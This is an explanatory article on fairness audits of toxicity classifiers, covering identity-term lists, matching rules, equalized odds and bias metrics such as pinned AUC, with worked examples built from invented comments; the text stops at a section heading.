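# Identity terms as a stand-in for demographic groups in fairness audits of toxicity classifiers, and the toxic comments they miss

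## What these audits measure and why they sort comments by words

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores written comments, usually from 0 to 1, by how toxic people are likely to find them. News sites, forums and social media platforms use these scores to decide which comments to publish, remove or pass to a moderator. A fairness audit checks whether the classifier makes more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others. The auditor therefore has to decide which group each comment concerns, and commonly does this by searching the text for identity terms. These are words or phrases that denote a demographic group, such as "lesbian" or "Jewish".

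The practice of sorting comments by words goes back to work published in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Sorting by words suits errors triggered by particular words, but it works poorly for comments that attack a group without using any word on the auditor's list.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

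In this field, a toxic comment usually means one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used that definition to train a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, and the classifier learned which wording tends to go with each label. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group, whereas a toxic comment may just insult another editor. Many studies measure hate speech or "offensive" language instead of toxicity, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those for toxicity.

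The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw offers for free. It received 500 million requests a day in 2021 (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are turning to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which judge each comment against a moderation policy written in ordinary language (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026).

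A score has no effect until someone sets a rule for using it. The operator of a website picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the software flags every comment that scores at or above it. The operator also decides what happens next. A moderator may read the comments with the scores as a guide, or read only those that score close to the threshold, or the software may delete flagged comments without human review. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw discourages full automation.

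Whatever the threshold, a classifier will make some errors. It may flag a non-toxic comment, which is a false positive, or miss a toxic one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of all non-toxic comments that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of all toxic comments that it misses. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Commercial services differ widely in their rates of each error. On a test set of 50,000 comments, half of them toxic, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's text-moderation service flagged 58.4% of the non-toxic comments and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones. Perspective flagged 3.3% of the non-toxic comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones.

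The trade-off between catching abuse and wrongly flagging harmless comments is harsher on a real platform, because abuse is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. In those 100,000 tweets, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag almost a thousand harmless ones, over three times the number of hateful ones. No threshold they tried caught most of the hate while keeping wrongful flags few. GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, caught much of the hate only by also flagging a great deal of harmless text. Ranking tweets by score still placed about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%, which is good enough to help moderators decide where to look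 first.

Plain accuracy is also a poor measure because toxic comments are rare. If 90% of comments are non-toxic, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, as Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023).

A false positive gets a harmless comment removed or held for review, which harms its writer and the people who would have read it. A false negative harms whoever the comment attacks. The same people can suffer both harms. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) observed in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that wrongly flagging a member of a targeted minority may penalise the victim of abuse, while missing an attack leaves the perpetrator unpunished.

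The harm an error does depends on how the operator uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagined a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, toxic or not. On a site that deletes flagged comments, people would struggle to discuss any topic where the word comes up naturally. On a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments would appear sooner, which would disadvantage people writing about something else. Dixon and colleagues therefore used "unintended bias" for a property of the model and "unfairness" for the effect of using it.

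### Equal error rates

Group fairness is the general idea that a system should treat groups of people comparably, and it has several formal versions. Demographic parity would require a classifier to flag the same share of comments for every group, however much abuse each group's comments contain. Equalized odds compares error rates instead, and audits of toxicity classifiers have mostly built on it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as follows. A prediction Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a protected attribute A and a true outcome Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome this becomes

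Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Here Y = 1 means the comment is toxic, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags it, and A is the group. When y = 0, the comparison covers only harmless comments, so the two groups must have the same false positive rate. When y = 1, it covers only toxic comments, so the classifier must catch the same share in both groups, and therefore miss the same share.

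Suppose an auditor has 1,000 comments about Muslims, 200 of them toxic, and 1,050 comments about Christians, 50 of them toxic. The classifier flags 160 of the 200 toxic comments about Muslims and 40 of the 50 about Christians, so it misses a fifth in each group. It also flags 40 of the 800 harmless comments about Muslims and 50 of the 1,000 about Christians, which is 5% in each group. The classifier satisfies equalized odds because these error rates are the same for both groups. It still violates demographic parity, because it flags 20% of all comments about Muslims and under 9% of those about Christians.

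Both halves of the condition matter, because a program that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero for every group but protects none of them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that counting only false positives could make the language a system handled worst look the most fairly treated.

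Hartmann and colleagues explain that any such comparison depends on two assumptions, that the toxicity labels are right and that the groups' comments are equally hard to judge. If one group's comments include more borderline cases, its error rates will rise for a reason that has little to do with bias in the classifier.

An auditor also needs a value of A for every comment before calculating anything. Assigning one is simple for a loan application because A describes the applicant. But a comment involves several people, and A could describe any of them.

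### Author, subject, target and reader

A group can have four roles in a comment: its members may write it, be its subject, be attacked by it, or read it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for text that language models generate, separating harm to the subject, the reader, the author and society at large. Harm to the subject was the most common kind, covered by 14 of the 17 benchmarks the paper surveyed.

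A comment's author may belong to a group that the comment neither discusses nor attacks. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an inoffensive way of saying "I saw him yesterday" in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans though not exclusive to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that Perspective gave the dialect version a toxicity score of 95% and the other version 6%. The difference comes from the author's way of speaking. Because the sentence isn't about any group, an audit of comments about Black people would leave it out.

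The sentence "Gay people are just like everyone else" is about gay people, but anyone could have written it. A classifier that correctly labels it non-toxic may still wrongly flag comments that gay people write about football.

The group a comment mentions is easy to confuse with the target of its attack. Dixon and colleagues generated a test sentence of the form "I am a gay person and I hate your guts and think you suck" and labeled it toxic. The sentence mentions gay people, but it attacks an unspecified "you", so flagging it correctly is no evidence that a classifier can catch an attack on gay people.

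A comment's text does not show who will read it, and "Morning, queers!" may be a friendly greeting to one reader and an insult to another. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people in each pool rated every comment on a four-point scale. The African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's on 12.5%. The differences ran in both directions, so an overall average would hide most of them. Of the comments with differences this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. An audit that takes its toxicity labels from one pool therefore reflects that pool's judgments, especially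 on comments that mention identities, which are the ones the audit is meant to examine.

### Bias against authors who write African American English

Research on the author's role has focused on African American English. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier flagged 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Twitter users rarely state their race on their accounts, so the researchers inferred dialect from the words of each tweet, using a model that drew on census data. They also examined tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The gap was smaller in these tweets, but the first classifier still labelled African American authors'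 tweets offensive 1.5 times as often as White authors'.

Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections, and in nine of eleven comparisons tweets in language associated with Black Americans received the negative label significantly more often. One classifier labelled 17% of these tweets offensive and 5% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 2% of tweets in language associated with White Americans. People had not labelled the tweets, so these flagging rates do not prove error as the false positive rates do. Davidson and colleagues argued, however, that racist language should, if anything, be more common in the tweets associated with White Americans.

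Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. When Sap and colleagues told raters a tweet's likely dialect, or asked them to think about its author's likely race, the average rating of how offensive the tweet could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later work found that developers can reduce this bias but that it persists in many tools. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to disregard signals of African American English, which substantially cut its false positives on that dialect with little loss in detecting hate speech. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six existing tools and still found the bias in most of them after controlling for grammar and meaning, though it was weaker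 in spoken interviews than in text from Twitter and YouTube. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. The "unbiased" version of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. It also scored "You're white" at 0.25 and "You're black" at 0.89.

Large language models have not removed the problem. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that four of them changed their hate-speech verdicts when researchers added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to a text. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with community members, and every system did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the models' stated reasons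 more than their decisions.

Sap and colleagues stressed that this sort of discrimination arises "even without explicit identity mentions". A search for identity terms will not find it.

### From "I am a gay man" to a list of terms

Identity-term audits grew out of a different fault, the high toxicity scores that classifiers gave to harmless comments. Dixon and colleagues traced the high score for "I am a gay man" to the comments on which Jigsaw had trained its classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments in their general test set were toxic, and if the same held for the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not, and there were few harmless examples in the training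 data to counter that pattern. Other terms, such as "black", showed no such skew. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so by the same calculation about 11% of the comments containing it were toxic, close to the average. "Atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in others.

They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, so that the skewed terms appeared in more harmless text. False positive rates for the different terms became more similar but not equal, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

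To show any of this they needed a definition of bias, which they narrowed twice. They started with a definition adapted from Hardt and colleagues, in which a model has unintended bias if it works better for some demographic groups than for others. Because their classifier had only text to work on, they changed this to working better on comments about one group than on comments about another. Finally, they compared the model's performance on comments containing one identity term with its performance on comments containing a different one, and counted a gap between them as unintended bias.

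A definition of fairness based on comments about people, rather than on people themselves, leaves out who writes or reads the comments. A classifier could satisfy it while wrongly flagging half of all harmless tweets in African American English. Selecting comments that contain a term, rather than comments about a group, replaces a judgement of meaning with a match of spelling. This can include a remark about black coffee and miss one about Black people that uses none of the terms. It also does not distinguish a comment's target from its subject, since the term counts the same whether the comment attacks the group, defends it or merely mentions it.

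Dixon and colleagues were open about this. They had chosen 51 terms by hand, and they called the focus on a small selection of terms "only a first step". They hoped later methods would depend less on individual words, and gave "white" and "black" as examples of words that people use in many contexts.

### Why auditors kept the word search

Six years later, Ashktorab and colleagues described identity keywords as a common way to find groups of text, and they reused the terms that Dixon and colleagues had chosen. Auditors use keywords largely for practical reasons. They seldom know who wrote the comments they receive, and they know even less about who read them. Dixon and colleagues presented their technique for exactly this situation.

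Collecting the missing information raises a privacy problem. Goyal and colleagues needed to know the race and sexual orientation of paid raters who had agreed to take part, but they still had an outside company recruit the raters and received only pseudonymised ratings. A platform that wanted the same information about all its commenters would have to ask for and store the details that people harassed for their race or sexual orientation have most reason to keep private.

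A word search needs none of this. It costs almost nothing to run over a million comments, it produces the same groups every time, and another auditor with the same list can check the result. Human judgement costs far more. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels for their 540,000 tweets. Word searches also still detect a real fault in classifiers. The five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited frequently relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, years after this fault became known.

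In the notation of equalized odds, a word search sets A = 1 for each comment that contains at least one of a group's listed terms and A = 0 for every other comment. A comment that attacks Muslims without using a listed term gets A = 0, the same value as a comment unrelated to Muslims. Rauh and colleagues warned of one such case, in which a comment refers to a group through coded terms that no explicit term list will detect. If the classifier fails to flag the attack as toxic, the error does not count towards the false negative rate for Muslims. This leaves open how many toxic comments about a group contain none of its terms and how classifiers treat them.

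## Choosing identity terms and matching them to comments

To compute an error rate for a group, an auditor needs a list of identity terms and a rule for deciding when a comment contains one. Both choices affect which toxic comments enter the audit. Ashktorab and colleagues searched for 50 terms from the list by Dixon and colleagues in Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million online comments that raters had labelled for toxicity and, in part, for the identities mentioned. At least one term appeared in 247,581 comments (13.7%), including 29,509 of the 144,334 toxic ones, about a fifth. Any attacks on groups that the list misses are among the other 114,825 toxic comments. Many of those comments presumably insult a single person and no group, so their total does not measure how many such attacks the list misses.

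### Choosing the groups

Some of the groups an audit compares are much easier to find by name than others. Rauh and colleagues point to what linguists call marking, where people write "the gay man" when a man is gay but just "the man" when he is straight. In Civil Comments, "gay" appears in 6,250 comments and "heterosexual" in 615. A search for "heterosexual" will mostly find comments that are already about sexual orientation, so they are a poor sample of comments about straight people. Rauh and colleagues advise choosing comparison groups that reflect the real differences in power between them.

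An auditor can instead compare the comments that match a group's terms with all the others, but this works badly if the terms are too common. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, audited a program that predicts which human rights a court case concerns. Their 40 gender terms matched 931 of 1,000 test judgments, which left only 69 for comparison. Their 23 ethnicity terms matched 136. They left out nationality words such as "British" because nearly every judgment names the state being sued, and those words would have put half the cases in the ethnic-minority group. Nationality words cause a similar problem in online comments. "American" appears in 38,160 of the Civil Comments and "Canadian" in 32,972, and a complaint about Canadian banks matches "Canadian" just as a complaint about Canadian people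 does.

### Collecting the terms

Dixon and colleagues' hand-picked list covers sexual orientation, gender, race, nationality, religion, age and disability, mostly with adjectives. They report 51 terms in the text, but their charts show 50, and a table of word frequencies includes "atheist", "feminist" and "islam", which are missing from the charts. The 50 charted terms include "jewish" but not "jew" or "jews", and "female" but not "woman" or "women". There is no term for Hindus. "Millennial" is misspelled as "millenial", so an exact search finds only comments with the same misspelling.

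*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduces a longer list, HolisticBias, which has 594 descriptors, such as "Deaf" and "Asian-American", on 13 demographic axes. The researchers, who worked at Meta, started with their own suggestions and used software and a dictionary database to find words with similar meanings. They then asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, to correct and extend the list. This process brings in words that outsiders would not think of, but it also produced descriptors that few auditors would need, such as "mustachioed", and a few invented words for testing how models handle unfamiliar terms.

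Both teams used their lists to fill blanks in template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person". A list that works in templates can fail when it is used to search real comments. "Black" can only mean a race in that template, but in a comment it may be a colour. The template doesn't need plural forms, but people often write in the plural. A rare term gets as many template sentences as a common one, but may match almost no real comments. Civil Comments contains 12 comments with "latinx", five with "taoist" and two with "nonbinary". None of them is toxic, so an auditor could not calculate a false negative rate for any of these terms.

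*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) introduced TIDAL, a lexicon better suited to searching. Its starting terms came from United Nations population tables, a coding scheme for ethnic and religious groups, glossaries by two LGBTQ organisations, and Wikipedia's list of names for nationalities. Language experts and software then added grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations with nouns for people, such as "trans folks". Each entry also records whether the term can be pejorative and whether it has a meaning unrelated to identity. TIDAL covers only three categories: race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and sexual orientation and gender. Klu and Sethi combined the first three because the boundaries between them differ from country to country. TIDAL omits age and disability, which both earlier lists include.

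The paper gives several sizes for TIDAL. The abstract and an appendix give a total of 15,123 terms. The main text gives 1,419 head entries (basic forms) and 13,709 related forms, which add up to 15,128. A comparison with other lists gives 1,565 head entries and 14,148 related forms, or 15,713 in all, while the appendix gives 1,277 head entries. About 1,400 head entries and 15,000 terms is a fair approximation, but an auditor should count the entries in the file the audit uses.

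The total also overstates how many more comments TIDAL can find. Two-thirds of the terms (10,090) are combinations with a noun for people, such as "trans folks". A search for "trans" already finds every comment containing that phrase, although the longer phrase helps rule out other meanings. Coverage is also uneven, with 13,762 terms for race, nationality or ethnicity, 1,046 for sexual orientation or gender, and 355 for religion.

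Newer lists vary just as widely in size. *MABPD* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting biased language, comes with 234 protected terms. The released file of these terms is identical to the copy in the program's code. The tool also has a separate lexicon of biased expressions, but the released lexicon file lacks some terms that the program uses, so anyone repeating an analysis from that file alone would be using a different list.

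### Word forms, slurs and reclaimed words

Adding word forms takes little work and prevents obvious gaps. A list with "muslim" needs "muslims", and a list for informal comments needs misspellings and abbreviations. Languages with richer grammar need more forms. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), a study of Slovene newspapers, extracted candidate adjectives by their endings, including old spellings of those endings, and linked each adjective to the noun for the group, so that "nemški" (German) counted towards "Nemci" (Germans). The study considered only candidates that occurred at least 90 times. A cut-off like this reduces the number of words to check, but it removes rare words, some of which may be insults.

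Whether to include slurs is a harder choice. A comment that attacks a group with a slur may contain no neutral term for the group, so an audit whose list has no slurs will miss it. But comments with slurs are mostly toxic and may be easy for a classifier to catch, so including them can make the classifier seem better at catching other attacks on the group than it is. Some slurs also have innocent meanings. Rauh and colleagues give the example of "redskin", which can describe a potato.

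The share of slurs varies widely between existing lists. TIDAL marks 216 of its terms (1.4%) as pejorative, and 124 of those can also be neutral. The lexicon in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), a study of Reddit, has 616 slurs for Black people, along with nine neutral terms and 28 coded expressions. An auditor can use labels such as TIDAL's to run the search with and without slurs and report both results.

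The mix of hostile and friendly uses of a reclaimed slur depends on the site. In Civil Comments, 24 of the 129 comments containing "queer" are toxic, or 19%. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, the share was about 48%, assuming that 9.6% of all the comments were toxic. Leaving out "queer" would remove mostly harmless comments from an audit on Civil Comments, but about half the comments it removed from an audit on the Wikipedia data would be toxic.

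### Rules for matching

The simplest rule, substring matching, looks for the letters of a term anywhere in the text. It finds "gay" in "gays", but also "asian" in "Caucasian", "indian" in "Indiana" and "old" in "told". Whole-word matching, or token matching, splits the text into words and matches only complete words. It avoids those errors but misses "gays" unless the list includes the plural. Lemma matching reduces every word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so one entry covers "Muslim" and "Muslims". It would not link "Christianity" to "Christian", because they are separate dictionary words.

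None of these rules can distinguish "black" in "Black neighbour" from "black" in "black coffee". The simplest remedy is to drop ambiguous words. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's language model, removes "straight", "white" and "black" from its rankings of the most frequent identity terms. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study that counted HolisticBias terms in training data, keeps such words but warns about the other meanings of "white" and "pan". Dropping ambiguous words is reasonable for a ranking, but an audit of race that dropped "black" and "white" would lose most of its material.

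Klu and Sethi instead used software that finds the noun an adjective modifies and keeps the match if that noun refers to a person. One version looks the noun up in a list of words for people. Another measures whether its meaning is closer to "person" and "people" or to "object" and "thing". Either method should keep "black neighbours" and discard "black coffee". But they may also discard "the black vote" and "a gay bar", which contain no noun for a person, even though a comment that mentions them may well concern the group.

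They also trained a named-entity recogniser to mark identity terms. This kind of program learns from labelled examples to mark certain kinds of expression in a text, such as names of people or places. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can learn without a rule about nouns that "black" before "coffee" is a colour.

An invented example shows how the choice of rule changes the result. Suppose the list for Black people contains only the word "black". The third rule in the table uses lemmas and discards a match if the word comes directly before a noun that doesn't refer to a person.

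| Comment | About Black people? | Substring | Whole word | Lemma with noun filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Black neighbours threw a great party. | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| Black drivers get stopped twice as often. | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| The black vote decided this election. | Yes | Match | Match | – |
| Blacks are ruining this town. | Yes | Match | – | Match |
| Blk people ruin everything. | Yes | – | – | – |
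| They should go back to the plantation. | Yes | – | – | – |
| I only drink black coffee. | No | Match | Match | – |
| My screen keeps going black. | No | Match | Match | Match |
| He tried to blackmail the mayor. | No | Match | – | – |
| This bus is always late. | No | – | – | – |

Precision is the share of matched comments that concern the group, and recall is the share of comments about the group that the rule matches. Substring matching matches seven comments, four of which concern the group, so its precision is 4/7, or 57%, and its recall is 4/6, or 67%. Whole-word matching has a precision of 3/5, or 60%, and a recall of 3/6, or 50%. The noun filter raises precision to 3/4, or 75%, and leaves recall at 50%.

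Three of the ten comments, the ones with "Blacks", "Blk" and "plantation", attack Black people. A list's match share for a group is the share of attacks on that group that it matches. Substring matching and the noun filter each find one of the three attacks. Whole-word matching finds none, even though it finds half of all comments about Black people. Adding "blacks" and "blk" to the list would let it find two of the three. The "plantation" comment contains no word for the group, so no spelling variant would help.

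### How well matching works on real comments

Klu and Sethi tested their rules on Civil Comments, using the raters' identity labels as the correct answers. They scored each rule with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. The recogniser scored 91.92%, lemma matching 91.13% and whole-word matching 91.11%. Substring matching scored lowest. The table gives the total errors they report across their three categories. A false positive here is a comment that the rule assigned to a category but the raters did not, and a false negative is the reverse. Neither depends on whether the comment is toxic.

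| Matching rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Substring | 40,746 | 1,616 |
| Whole word, all forms | 7,240 | 956 |
| Lemma, basic forms only | 6,546 | 1,433 |
| Lemma with list of nouns for people | 5,142 | 2,397 |
| Trained recogniser | 5,799 | 1,386 |

Compared with plain lemma matching, the noun filter removed 1,404 false positives but added 964 false negatives. More than half of the added false negatives concerned race, nationality and ethnicity, where they rose from 32 to 586. The version based on similarity of meaning missed 570 comments in that category. For religion, even whole-word matching missed 804 comments and wrongly included only 206, perhaps because people often discuss a religion without using a word for its followers.

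F1 scores above 90% do not show that word lists find nearly every comment about a group, because Klu and Sethi counted an annotation as valid only if it matched an entry in their lexicon. The recogniser got no credit for marking a slur or phrase that the lexicon lacked, so it could beat a word search by rejecting wrong meanings but not by finding new terms. It is unclear from the paper whether the same condition applied to the raters' labels. If it did, comments about a group that contained no listed term were excluded from the test and could not count as misses.

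The recogniser's training had a similar limit. Klu and Sethi noticed that some of the raters' labels were wrong, so they trained it only on labels that agreed with whole-word matching. This gave cleaner examples but excluded comments that the raters had assigned to a group and the list had missed. Some of the false positives in the table may also be correct matches that the raters overlooked.

The scores also combine toxic and harmless comments. Only about 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so a rule could miss many of the toxic ones and still score well. Klu and Sethi ran a second test on C4, a large collection of web pages. C4 has no identity labels, so they used the results of whole-word matching as the correct answers. The test therefore measures how closely the other rules agree with whole-word matching, but it can't show what whole-word matching misses.

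They acknowledge that their lexicon leaves out expressions such as "same-sex marriage", which implies a group without naming it, "temple" for religion, and references to stereotypes such as "kinky hair". They also told the people marking identity terms by hand to exclude places of worship, personal names and pronouns, so a demand to shut down the local mosque would not count as mentioning Muslims.

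A newer tool does more to remove posts that use a keyword in an unrelated sense. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about race, skin tone, sexuality, age, disability and body weight. They searched for exact keywords, including slurs, and dropped posts that were not in English, since "gay" is also a word in Spanish, French and Filipino. To remove irrelevant posts, they then trained a classifier for each topic on about 1,500 hand-rated posts. Finally, they used rules to exclude phrases that the classifiers had misclassified, such as "black-and-white" and the name of the television character Walter White.

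Two people then checked 700 of the remaining comments. Both judged 3.3% irrelevant, and at least one judged 6.1% irrelevant. By the stricter count, the worst topics were skin tone (9.3%) and race (8.0%). These figures measure only precision, because the checks covered comments that had passed the filters, not those that the filters had removed or the initial search had missed. When a classifier needed retraining, Hemmatian and colleagues also tuned it to exclude borderline comments. The method is well suited to studying how people discuss a group, but an auditor looking for missed attacks would also have to sample the discarded comments.

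A recogniser can also shrink a group sharply. When El Kacemi and colleagues replaced their ethnicity keywords with an existing recogniser, the group fell from 136 judgments to 59. Their main finding, that a technique meant to reduce bias had not done so, held for both versions, but in a group of 59 a few cases can noticeably shift an error rate. *HebID* (2025), a study of Hebrew political texts, notes in its review of earlier systems for finding group references that trained recognisers, like word lists, are still limited to explicit mentions.

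### Merging terms into groups

A single term often matches too few toxic comments to give a reliable error rate, so auditors combine terms. Combining "elderly" with "old people" is reasonable because both refer to the same group. Combining terms for all religions is riskier. In Civil Comments, 22% of the comments containing "muslim" are toxic, compared with 6% of those containing "catholic". A classifier could have very different error rates for these two groups and still have an acceptable average for "religion".

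Some term lists put words in the wrong group. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used keywords to select training data for language models, and its lists put "gay" and "lesbian" under non-binary gender, "middle eastern" under white, and "sophisticated" under middle age. Software will calculate a figure for each of these groups without any warning, so someone who knows the groups should check the list before anyone uses the results.

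The auditor also has to decide how to handle overlapping terms. Under whole-word matching, a comment containing "african american" also matches "african" and "american", and would count towards Americans in general unless the auditor gives the longer phrase priority. The auditor should normally count a comment about a Black lesbian under both Black people and lesbians.

### How practitioners use the groups

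Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for a social media site. Model A was a standard classifier. The researchers had trained Model B to classify a comment the same way when one identity term replaced another, and Model C to perform similarly across groups of comments defined by identity terms. Participants first saw the models' overall accuracy, and 88% chose Model A.

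The participants then saw results for comments that matched sets of terms. One set was "african", "african american" and "black". With whole-word matching, "african american" adds nothing to this set, because "african" already matches every comment that contains it. On comments matching this set, Model A flagged 94.2% of the toxic ones but passed only 59.5% of the harmless ones. Half of the participants now chose Model C, while 42% still chose Model A. Everyone who still chose Model A said they did so because it caught the most toxic comments about minority groups, but they had only seen how it handled toxic comments that contained a listed term.

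The participants also defined 62 groups of their own. Of these, 81% combined different identities from one category, as in "liberal, democrat, progressive, socialist", 14% used near-synonyms, and 5% mixed categories, for example "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color) with "transgender". Several found it hard to think of suitable words, and they ranked this the least helpful of the four ways of exploring the models. Some drew on personal experience, which led Ashktorab and colleagues to recommend that people from varied backgrounds take part in testing.

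Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that a toxic comment may be about a group without mentioning it. They leave other ways of grouping such comments to future work.

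## Computing bias scores from the matched groups

The list sorts the test set into two sets of comments for each identity term or group. The subgroup contains the comments that match, and the background contains all the others, including any attacks on the group that the list missed. Toxicity labels then split each set into toxic and non-toxic comments. The usual bias measures compare a classifier's results across these four sets. Some require a score threshold, while others use the scores directly.

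Sixteen invented comments, four in each set, are enough to work through the measures by hand:

| Set | Scores |
|---|---|
| Subgroup, non-toxic | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Subgroup, toxic | 0.65, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |
| Background, non-toxic | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Background, toxic | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |

### Differences in error rates

The simplest measures follow directly from equalized odds. Dixon and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on their whole test set (FPR) and on the comments containing each term t (FPRₜ), and did the same for the false negative rate (FNR). They then added up the differences over all the terms:

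False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

A large false positive equality difference means the classifier flags harmless comments much more often with some terms than with others. A large false negative equality difference means it misses toxic comments much more often with some terms than with others. Because the formulas use absolute values, a high rate for one term cannot cancel out a low rate for another. But the total does not show which terms the classifier handles badly, or whether it flags comments containing them too often or too rarely. The total also grows with every term on the list, so auditors cannot compare totals from lists of different lengths.

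When Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, the false positive equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 and the false negative equality difference fell from 36.73 to 30.73. Each metric sums the differences for about 50 terms, and no single difference can exceed 1, so the maximum for one classifier is about 50. They trained each classifier ten times, so the published figures are probably totals for all ten runs. If so, the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the passages were added and 11 afterward.

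Both measures need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the two error rates were equal on their general test set. In the 16-comment example, the classifier catches every toxic comment at a threshold of 0.5, but it also flags two of the four harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background ones. The overall false positive rate is then 25% and the subgroup's is 50%, so this subgroup adds 0.25 to the sum. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier flags no harmless comments in either set and misses one toxic comment in each, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. An auditor who tested only at 0.75 would therefore not notice that an operator using 0.5 was treating the group unfairly.

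### Pinned AUC

Measures based on AUC don't require a threshold. To calculate an AUC, the auditor pairs every toxic comment with every non-toxic one and counts the share of pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

Calculating a separate AUC for each subgroup can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues showed this with an imaginary classifier that gave comments containing "short" higher scores than comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they were toxic. The AUC was 0.93 for each word, because toxic comments with "short" still mostly outscored harmless comments with "short". On all the comments together, the AUC was 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" outscored many toxic comments with the other words. This lower AUC showed that there was a problem, but not which word caused it.

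Their solution, pinned AUC, is the AUC on a mixture of comments from one subgroup and an equal number from the full test set. It was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other words.

A team that included all five inventors of pinned AUC soon abandoned it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that the measure depends on how many of a subgroup's comments are toxic as well as on how the classifier scores them. They took the template sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic, and deleted a random half of the harmless ones. The pinned AUC of an early version of Perspective rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 repetitions, which made the classifier look less biased even though it had not changed.

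Real comments nearly always have this kind of imbalance. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments that raters marked as being about homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. Pinned AUC is therefore safe only on a test set where every group has the same share of toxic comments.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

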